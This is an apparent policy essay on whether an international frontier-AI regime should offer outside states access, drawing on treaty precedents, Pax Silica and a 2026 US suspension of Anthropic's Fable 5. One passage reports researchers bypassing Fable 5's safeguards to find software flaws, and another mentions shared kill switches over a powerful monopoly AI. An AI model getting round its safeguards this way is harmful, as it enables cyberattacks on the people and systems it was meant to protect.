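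Raising the benefit of membership to 13 works better. Joining is then worth 9, while good standing is worth only 8 even if *a* is 9, so both states join. They would join at any *a* below 10, so a regime that can offer 13 does not need outside access to persuade either of them. Cutting the cost of membership from 4 to 1 would have the same effect, and a regime might find it easier to offer lighter inspections or more votes than more AI.

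The regime may not have the resources to offer 13. If 100 hesitant states and one rival all receive the extra 3, the regime gives out 303 to change one government's decision. It could give the extra 3 to the rival alone, but the other members would soon ask for the same.

Generous terms for outside states can therefore encourage restraint but leave the regime with fewer members. How much the loss of a member matters depends on the state. A regime needs active help from countries that make chips and chip-making machines, because a Dutch or South Korean government could do no frontier training itself and still allow exports to a rival. It needs only restraint from a country with no large data centres, and would probably get that without offering anything.

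The model also treats each state's decision as independent of the others'. In practice, membership is more valuable when other states have joined, and being left out does more harm.

### Trade penalties and climate clubs

Economists have studied this problem mostly for environmental treaties, where every country would like the others to do the work. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) assumes that nobody can force a country to sign, so a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In its basic model, a treaty could attract many countries only when cooperation achieved little more than they would have achieved separately. When cooperation could have achieved much more, only two or three countries signed.

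Barrett's *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997) models a treaty whose signatories can refuse to trade with non-signatories. When few countries have signed, refusing mainly hurts the signatories, who would lose most of their trade, so nobody believes the threat. When most have signed, the outsiders would lose most of their trade, so they do better by joining and the members never have to carry out the threat. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, one with hardly any signatories and one in which every country signs. To reach the second, Barrett proposed that the treaty take effect only after a minimum number of ratifications, so that no country has to give up trade until enough others have done so.

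An AI regime might need fewer members than Barrett's model suggests, because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. The middle-power coalition described earlier would start at 20 per cent of world GDP. A general trade ban by a group that size would hurt its own members most, but a ban on lithography machines would not.

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) estimates how large a trade penalty has to be to persuade countries to join a climate club. Members agree to a minimum carbon price at home and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

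Without a tariff, no club that made serious emission cuts survived. At the two lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought in every region. At $50 a tonne the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to come close to full participation, and at $100 even 10 per cent was not enough.

Small tariffs persuade countries to join in this model because modest climate policy costs them little. A country whose exports to the club equal 20 per cent of its income loses about 0.6 per cent of its income if it cuts its prices enough to absorb a 3 per cent tariff. That loss can exceed the cost of a low carbon price, but it would hardly persuade a government to give up an AI programme it regards as essential to its security. The model's result for a $100 carbon price is probably a better guide to how a rival would respond.

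A small tariff is a believable threat because foreign sellers respond by lowering their prices, which slightly benefits the countries that impose it. A monopoly developer, by contrast, loses revenue when it refuses customers.

Nordhaus also assumed that new trade law would forbid retaliation. A rival in an AI race would be free to retaliate, and China has shown that it can. In April and October 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The restrictions forced the United States to compromise on tariffs, according to *Pax Silica*, a study by Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts (2026) for the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs.

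The European Union's carbon border charge, which applies to imports from January 2026, is a partial trial of the idea. It covers a few goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser. An importer pays less if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, so a foreign government can reduce the charge by setting its own carbon price, without joining anything. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market, while Russia complained to the World Trade Organization. It is too early to tell which response will be more common.

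### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of a trade ban in a nearly universal treaty is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1990 its members banned imports from non-members of the main ones, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and in 1993 they banned exports to non-members too. They also banned imports of some products containing the chemicals. They considered banning goods made with them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided this was impractical.

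The protocol also set a minimum level of participation, as Barrett recommends. It could not take effect until at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol let the parties keep trading with a non-party if their annual meeting found that the non-party had complied fully with the controls and reported its data. This is close to Forethought's idea of good standing, but less generous. A compliant non-party kept its ordinary trade but had to make the same cuts as a member, with no vote and no claim on the fund that helped developing countries pay for substitutes. In the model's terms, its costs were about as high as a member's and its benefits were lower, so it had little reason to stay outside for long. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by September 2009.

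The Montreal Protocol's trade ban probably persuaded some states to join. Duncan Brack, who reviewed the evidence in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), thought it had influenced several countries, including South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods and joined in 1992.

Other things changed at the same time. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to make their cuts. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and substitutes soon became cheaper. Scientists had also confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

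Two statistical studies offer some evidence, but neither isolates the effect of the ban. *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) compared cuts in CFC emissions across 61 countries in the late 1980s. Richer countries cut more, and the overall pattern fitted what countries might have done voluntarily. This suggests that early members gave up little by signing.

*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) uses the dates on which 140 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. It estimates that each ratification made others more likely, whereas the opposite would happen if countries waited for others to solve the problem. Barrett's theory predicts this result when a trade ban gets stronger with each new member. But diplomatic pressure could produce the same pattern, and so could firms that wanted a single world market for substitutes.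 The ban also applied to all non-parties on the same dates, so there is no comparison group of similar countries that escaped it.

An AI regime could copy the ban more easily than the conditions around it. CFCs had substitutes, and no government thought its survival depended on making CFCs.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons are closer to frontier AI, because some governments did think they needed them. The convention that bans them took effect in April 1997. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, or lists, and its limits on trade with outside states are strictest for the chemicals that are traded least. Members may not supply outside states with anything on the first list, which consists mostly of weapons agents and has almost no commercial use. Since April 2000 they have also been barred from trading chemicals on the second list with outside states. The third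 list contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Members can still sell these to outside states that certify a peaceful use.

The United States is the clearest case of trade limits helping to win a ratification. The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention and warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. But the United States was a hesitant state rather than a rival, and it gave up little by joining because Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985.

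The trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention have done much less to persuade governments that wanted such weapons. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified. Syria stayed out for 16 years despite the limits, and joined in 2013 only after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States threatened air strikes and Russia helped arrange a deal. Most of the other 190 or so members had no chemical weapons, and many would probably have joined without any penalty for staying out.

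The limits also affect Taiwan, which cannot join because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Taiwan has announced that it complies, but the convention, unlike the Montreal Protocol, makes no exception for outsiders that comply. An AI regime with a similar gap would penalise a territory that makes most of the world's advanced processors.

### Peaceful nuclear technology and India's exemption

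The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies more on an offer. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The treaty took effect in 1970, and all but a few states have joined.

For the first two decades of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states outside it could get much the same technology on easier terms. Members had to open all their nuclear activities to inspectors, while outside states only had to allow inspection of what they imported. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, which had refused to sign the treaty, up to eight power reactors and the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium.

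The main suppliers closed this gap in 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting countries, agreed to sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, as the model predicts when *a* falls.

But Argentina and Brazil had both replaced military governments with civilian ones in the 1980s, and in 1991 they had set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. By the time they joined the treaty, they had already accepted most of its restrictions. India, Pakistan and Israel did not respond to the stricter rule.

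South Korea is better evidence that specific terms can persuade a state to join. In the early 1970s it was secretly planning nuclear weapons. Canada and the United States made reactor sales and loans depend on its joining the treaty, and it ratified in April 1975. But it kept trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium until January 1976, when it gave way to further American pressure. It was also an ally that depended on American troops, which gave Washington more influence than the reactors did.

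Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), argues that the nuclear nonproliferation regime offers general treaty terms to states that lose little by complying and individual deals to states that lose more, and leaves out states that would demand too much. An AI regime that did the same would not have to give every member the extra benefits that only some states need to be persuaded.

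MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how to deal with governments that seek a dangerous technology. Other countries imposed sanctions on North Korea and sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. But both states had already joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither case shows whether penalties persuade outside states to join.

India is the main example of a state that obtained generous terms without joining. The treaty recognises only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and India first tested in 1974, so it would have had to disarm to join. In September 2008, after three years of American diplomacy and some resistance from Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 rule. In return, India placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test. It kept its weapons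 and left the other eight reactors uninspected. It has since bought uranium, which it badly needed, from several countries.

Critics objected that India's exemption rewarded a country for staying out and would lead members to question their own obligations. No member has since left the treaty to seek the same terms, perhaps because few could have obtained them. India got them because suppliers wanted access to its large market and the United States wanted an ally against China. India would not have joined the treaty without the exemption, because it was not going to disarm.

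After the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules, Pakistan asked for a similar exemption. The group has not granted it, though China has continued to build reactors in Pakistan. An AI regime that made a special deal with one rival should expect others to ask for the same. Unlike India, which kept its nuclear weapons, that rival would also have to give up its AI programme. Studies of whether nuclear aid helped recipients build weapons don't show whether better terms persuade states to join, since the same aid could recruit a state and help it build weapons.

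### Whether a rival would believe the offer

These cases suggest that ordinary benefits are least effective with the states that value the forbidden technology most. *Sharing the AI Windfall* addresses this problem by distinguishing benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient against the provider. Financial aid and monitored use of a model are usually benefit-sharing, while national-security technology and a right to help control the most advanced models are power-sharing. A state asked to give up its own AI programme may want power, because money alone would leave it vulnerable to whoever controls the technology.

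The essay is about what the United States might offer, and one option falls short of membership. The United States could share narrow defensive AI with a competitor that promised to stop certain dangerous work and not to steal model weights. Like good standing, this arrangement gives access in exchange for restraint.

The essay also lists ways to vary the quality of access. A supplier could offer models one to three generations old, slow them down, limit how many copies run at once, or block some kinds of answer. A monopoly developer could use these to set *a* fairly precisely. If outside access made hesitant states reluctant to join, the developer could delay new models for outsiders without withdrawing the old ones.

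Credibility is a larger difficulty. Suppose the regime promises a rival the benefit of 13, but the rival thinks it will receive this with probability *q*, and will have incurred the 4 and lost its programme by the time it finds out. Joining is then worth 13*q* − 4. If outside access is not on offer, the rival, whose decision matters most, joins only when this is more than 7, which requires *q* to be above about 85 per cent. The hesitant state needs only about 54 per cent.

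*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests some remedies. The parties could proceed in small, reversible steps. China, for example, would pause its programme but keep it intact until the other side had delivered. Each party could put valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke the deal. International inspectors could check that both sides complied.

But the essay concedes that these may stop working if one side's AI becomes so powerful that it can break promises with almost no consequences. That is a serious problem for a monopoly, which would be designed to have the most capable AI in the world. A rival that foresaw this would put less trust in even a very generous offer. Votes and shared control of the kill switches could help more than a larger profit share, because members would keep them after the monopoly became powerful.

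The essay's precedent is the Marshall Plan, which gave American aid to Western Europe after the Second World War. The United States formally offered the aid to Eastern Europe too, but Stalin turned it down and made Poland and Czechoslovakia refuse, although both had been interested. The plan strengthened ties with countries that were already inclined to cooperate, but it did not win over the Soviet Union.

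### Who inside the country gains

The model treats a state as a single person who weighs gains and losses. Critics who study political economy (the incentives of groups within a country) object that nobody in government makes this calculation. A treaty might bring China cheaper medicine and a share of profits, but the losses would fall on particular AI companies and on the cities that rely on them for growth and prestige. Local officials could agree to the national policy and then help their companies evade it.

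During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A regime that counts a country as a member from the day it signs would miss this kind of evasion. The same problem could arise in any country with a strong AI industry, including the United States, where AI companies could lobby for exceptions.

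The terms should therefore benefit those who can block compliance. The American chemical industry lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention because its own exports were at risk, and manufacturers of CFC substitutes also had a commercial interest in the Montreal Protocol. An AI regime could offer companies in a joining state contracts to host the monopoly's data centres or adapt its models, and offer their researchers jobs. A share of the profits paid to a finance ministry might do less to secure compliance, even if it were worth more to the country as a whole.

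Incentives also change after a state joins. China now depends on foreign chip technology, so access to it is worth a lot. If China's own industry catches up, it will gain less from membership and more from racing, even though the treaty is the same. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 and left it in 2002 to build missile defences. A regime would need to keep improving its terms, or make leaving unattractive from the start.

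### Pax Silica

The closest current example of a club for AI is Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI and to rely less on China. It does not limit training, so it is evidence only of how states respond to an invitation to join a favoured group.

Pax Silica grew from seven countries at its launch in December 2025 to 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. The first seven were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Later signatories include India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines, Germany and Italy, along with several Latin American and Nordic countries.

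The European Union joined Pax Silica in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). France has not signed in its own name. French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that cites Euronews.

Joining commits a state to little on paper, because the Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding. The benefits are unclear. Signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), but foreign companies appear unable to take part in the related American export programme. In April Byrappa and colleagues could not establish what distinguished signatories from the non-signatories who also attended.

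The United States chose its partners largely for what they could supply. Australia has minerals, South Korea makes memory chips, and the Gulf states have energy and money. The two outsiders it most needed, the Netherlands and Taiwan, had little reason to sign because the chip industry already depended on them. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, stayed out through the spring despite repeated American requests. In June, Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the group, announced that the Netherlands had joined, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Taiwan attended the same summit as a non-signatory, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026).

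States that matter to the supply chain can also receive benefits without signing. The State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) sets aside about $50 million for a system to track and verify shipments of AI components, starting in Panama and then extending to other partners. Its list of 21 priority economies includes Indonesia, Taiwan, Turkey and Vietnam, none of which has signed. The department wants to reach potential partners as well as existing ones. When an applicant asked about projects in countries such as Nigeria, the State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) limited the work to the economies on the list.

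In November ten of the signatories went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The ten were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

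Participation falls as the commitments become more demanding. ITIF counts 35 countries that signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI, 25 that signed the main declaration, and only ten that signed a statement on protecting technology. The United States may have invited fewer countries to sign the technology statement, so the others did not necessarily refuse. The counts still fit Nordhaus's model, in which a higher carbon price made it harder for a club to attract members. A commitment to give up frontier training would be far more demanding than any of the three.

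Some states also avoid choosing between groups. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong both to Pax Silica and to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped to set up in Shanghai. While two groups compete for members, a state can benefit from both and give up very little to either. A monopoly regime would have to forbid this, at least for frontier AI, and a hesitant state would then see the loss of the other group's benefits as a reason not to join.

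## Does access reduce or feed outside states' own AI programmes?

A state that declines to join does the regime little harm unless it builds frontier AI or helps somebody else build it. Access to the regime's AI could replace a national programme, because a government that can buy a good model has less reason to spend billions on a worse one. Access could also help such a programme by teaching local engineers, speeding up their work and saving money. Exclusion could deprive a programme of skills, tools and chips, or it could convince a government that it needs AI nobody can take away.

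These effects can all operate at once, and the order of events matters. Suppose a hesitant state values having its own frontier system at 10, while a rival, which also has military reasons for wanting one, values it at 20. Building one costs 12. Access to the regime's models is worth 5 to either state, and its engineers learn enough from them to cut the building cost to 8. A state that builds its own system loses access, as it would under Forethought's plan.

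| | Hesitant state: build | Hesitant state: don't build | Rival: build | Rival: don't build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never has access | −2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Has access | 2 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Has access, then loses it | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The hesitant state does not build its own AI if the regime never gives it access, or while it has access. But if the regime grants access and later withdraws it, the state keeps the skills it gained, and building brings a gain of 2 instead of a loss. It then starts a programme that it would otherwise never have started. Fear of losing access could have the same effect. If the state thought it more than 60 per cent likely to lose access, that access would be worth less than 2 to it on average, and it would do better to build straight away.

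The rival builds in every case, and access only makes its programme cheaper.

Nobody can observe these values directly. The best evidence would compare what similar states, some with access and some without, spent on their own programmes over time. Such comparisons are rare because suppliers give access to friendly states and deny it to states they already suspect. Timing is also useful evidence, since a programme that began before a state lost access cannot be a response to the loss.

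### Nuclear aid and nuclear weapons

Researchers have studied this question most closely for nuclear technology, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with peaceful uses to states that give up the bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) assembled more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000 to transfer civilian nuclear technology, materials or know-how. Using statistical tests and case studies, he found that recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to end up with a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

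For example, Canada agreed in the 1950s to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor.

*Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) replies to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal. Kroenig's book, *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), traces the danger to a narrower class of help, such as plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. If only such sensitive help is dangerous, a regime can share most things and guard a few, but if training scientists is dangerous too, it has no safe place to draw the line between what it shares and what it guards.

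Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studies the technical cooperation programme that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs alongside its inspections. Because the agency is an international body, it is the closest parallel to a monopoly developer. The paper finds that states which received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps that turn uranium into reactor fuel and deal with it afterwards) were more likely to pursue weapons. This fits Kroenig's narrower view, because some of those steps can produce material for a bomb.

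Statistical controls can account for a state's wealth or its hostile neighbours, but not for a leader's private wish for a bomb. Some of the states in these studies may have sought agreements because they had already decided to build one. That would weaken the claim that help makes states want a bomb, though the help would be just as useful to a government that already wanted one.

### Why most countries with reactors never sought a bomb

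Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that researchers have overstated the danger of proliferation. He accepts that a power programme trains scientists and that its reactors produce plutonium. It also creates a nuclear agency that may later lobby for a weapon, and gives the government an innocent reason to buy equipment that could make bomb fuel. But he thinks the programme's political effects make proliferation less likely.

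Miller counted 28 countries that had power reactors in operation or under construction between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. They include Japan, Finland and Ukraine, which all had threatening neighbours. Another 17 countries pursued weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor joined an electricity grid. Only five of those (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) started a power programme before pursuing weapons. Iran is a doubtful case, because work on its reactor had stopped by the time its weapons programme began. Only Argentina already had a reactor running, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

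Thirty-three countries had a nuclear power programme before they had any weapons programme, and five of them (15 per cent) went on to pursue weapons. Twelve countries pursued weapons without first having a power programme, but they came from a much larger group, so the raw rate was higher among countries with power programmes. Those countries were also richer on average and better able to afford a bomb. Miller also compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000 and found that those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, or to acquire them once they had tried. With so few cases, though, this comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

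Another difference is that Miller counted power reactors, while Fuhrmann counted agreements. A country could receive training for decades without ever starting on a power station.

Miller's explanation has two parts, one of which is that a nuclear power programme attracts scrutiny. A country with such a programme buys equipment from foreign companies, which intelligence agencies can watch, and inspectors usually visit its reactors, so a country that wants to avoid attention does better without one. Iraq's weapons programme became harder to detect after Israel bombed and destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq then acquired technology for enriching uranium largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could identify no weapons programme there, partly because it expected Iraq to need a large reactor. By the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapon.

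The other part is dependence on foreign suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as did the five countries whose companies built most reactors. A government that tried to build a bomb therefore risked its electricity supply.

A supplier of supervised access to an AI model would handle every request, so it could notice engineers asking how to design a large training run, and it could end the service in seconds. If a state received nothing, the regime would have only satellites and informants to detect an AI programme there.

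But a frontier model can write and test training code, whereas a power station cannot help to design a bomb. Access that lets the regime watch a state's engineers could also make them more productive, so its value to the regime depends on blocking requests that would advance the state's own AI programme. Blocking is imperfect, and engineers could also learn a good deal from questions that look innocent.

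### Sanctions deter programmes that have not started

If dependence restrains states, a threat to cut off trade should work best on those that still have trade to lose. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that it did. He argues that since Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made American sanctions a credible response to a nuclear weapons programme, sanctions have deterred states from starting programmes but have failed to halt those already under way.

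The success of sanctions in deterring nuclear programmes is hard to see because the list of sanctions cases leaves out the governments that were deterred. It includes only those that expected sanctions and went ahead anyway, so studying them alone makes sanctions look useless. In a roundtable on Miller's later book from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions convincing. Other things also discouraged new programmes in those years, including the growing membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed to the decline.

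The finding counts against giving outside states nothing from the start. A state that buys the regime's models and builds its hospitals and tax office around them has a strong reason not to risk losing them. A state that gets nothing can start frontier training without losing any AI services, so the regime would have to threaten to cut off some other kind of trade. The nuclear record suggests that neither threat would stop a rival whose programme is already running.

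Denying particular technologies has had mixed results. In the 1970s the United States tried to stop other suppliers from selling enrichment or plutonium plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Miller judges that it at least partly succeeded each time. Pakistan lost a French plutonium plant but built a bomb anyway, using centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had copied while working for a Dutch company. Miller also cites research by Scott Kemp showing that most countries that developed centrifuges by themselves did so undetected.

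Frontier training would be harder to hide than centrifuges as long as it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. It becomes easier to hide each time better algorithms reduce the computing needed.

### Free satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is a better test of whether free access replaces national programmes. The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS). After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Reagan promised that civilians everywhere could use it for free. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, limiting its accuracy to about 100 metres.

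Nearly every country has relied on GPS instead of building its own system. The exceptions are states with money and a security motive, which built their own despite having free access to GPS. The European Union approved its system, Galileo, in March 2002, less than two years after the civilian GPS signal became about ten times more accurate. European governments wanted business for their space industry, but they also disliked depending on a signal that the American military could degrade or switch off in a war. Galileo has cost more than €10 billion and began its first services in December 2016. The United States opposed it at first, then agreed in 2004 to make the two systems compatible, and most new phones now use both.

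China's experience is less clear-cut. It began its BeiDou navigation system in 1994, two years before the Taiwan crisis that a popular account gives as the cause, when Chinese missiles supposedly lost their GPS signal. In 2003 China joined Galileo and pledged €200 million. It got a smaller role than it wanted and decided to build a global system itself, which it completed in 2020. A Reuters investigation in 2013 reported that China had bought European atomic clocks, the most delicate part of a navigation satellite, during the partnership. Half-hearted cooperation may therefore have both taught China something and given it a reason to build its own system.

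GPS is weak evidence on whether access feeds a state's own programme, because using a satellite signal does not teach anyone to build satellites. Galileo's €10 billion, spread over many years, is also about one per cent of the $1 trillion that Forethought projects for the largest training run. Many governments that could afford Galileo could not afford such a run, so access might replace national programmes in more states in AI than it did in navigation.

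### China's space station

China built its own space station while excluded from the international one. Since 2011 an American law, the Wolf Amendment, has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special clearance. China never joined the International Space Station, although Chinese officials had expressed interest. It launched the core of its own station, Tiangong, in 2021 and completed it in 2022.

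The Chinese government approved its human spaceflight programme in 1992, with a space station as the last stage. That was 19 years before the Wolf Amendment, so the dates do not support commentators who say the ban created a competitor. The amendment closed off one way joint work might have replaced China's plan, but nobody knows whether China would have given it up.

Exclusion by the United States also did not deprive China's space programme of foreign help, because Russia was a willing supplier and had sold it spacecraft technology and astronaut training in the 1990s. China has since become a supplier itself, and agreed in 2025 to take a Pakistani astronaut to its Tiangong space station. If an AI regime excluded China, China could likewise become a supplier of AI and compete with the regime for the loyalty of hesitant states.

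### The suspension of June 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic demonstrated Mythos, an AI model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It limited an early version to vetted organisations through Project Glasswing, which grew to about 200 members. On 9 June it released a newer model, Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and put a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, on general sale.

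Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

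The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities when the company ran the same tests on them. So foreigners could already get from China what the United States was withholding, at least for the flaws in the report.

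Security may not have been the only motive. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes rival explanations in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. One is Anthropic's continuing dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Another is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

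Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in health care, power and water systems. At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in France on 15 June, several delegations discussed wider access with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Their idea was to let in "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The proposal resembled members-only terms, with one government choosing the members.

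The US order shut out ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, but some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to the preview version of Mythos (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

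The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Under the conditions reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Foreign customers thus regained access through an agreement between Anthropic and the US government in which they had no part.

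Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer than the American organisations. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still arranging with the government to extend the model to partners abroad. On 10 September, 11 weeks after the American organisations got access, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had received the model, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Techzine reports that negotiations had begun in late May and involved months of argument over what ENISA could do with the model, so the order does not explain the whole delay. ENISA may use it only for defence. OpenAI had meanwhile given the agency two of its models.

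### Reactions and spending

Many foreign politicians and executives treated the suspension as a reason to build their own AI. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers complained of a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed AI it controlled. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said his country had to "build out and diversify". Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call", as quoted in Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (2026). He had a commercial interest in saying so, because Cohere sells AI to governments that want to avoid depending on American companies.

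These statements committed no money, and the larger plans predated the order. The European Commission's package to promote European AI and Canada's plan to develop an alternative with like-minded countries both came out in early June, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). France had already begun moving its civil servants from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video system, but that is not an AI programme. The plans show that governments were already worried about depending on American technology, but not that losing access made them spend more.

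Better evidence would be a government that approved funding for a national model after 12 June without having planned to before. The 19 days without Fable 5 probably produced few such cases, because governments take longer than that to prepare a budget and the best reason for doing so disappeared when access returned on 1 July. Rieger found that Canadians drew two lessons from the episode: relying on American technology is risky, and countries such as Canada should secure guaranteed access to foreign models. The second lesson is an argument for a better contract, but not necessarily for a national programme.

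China's chip spending is a clearer example. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. In May 2024 China set up its third state fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), 69 per cent more than the second. But the second fund, set up in 2019, was 47 per cent larger than the first, set up in 2014. China was therefore increasing its spending before the 2022 controls, though American measures against the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei had also begun before the second fund. The controls probably account for part of the growth, but how much is unknown.

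The June suspension is also an imperfect guide to how states would react to a treaty. One government imposed it on its allies without notice, and they could do nothing to qualify for an exemption. A regime with published terms should cause less alarm, because outside states would know in advance how to keep their access. But the suspension was short and left other models on the market. Countries cut off by a monopoly developer would have no rival supplier such as OpenAI to turn to, and their exclusion might last for years. Reactions in June could therefore overstate the resentment a treaty would cause and understate how much governments would spend on alternatives.

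### Chips and rival suppliers

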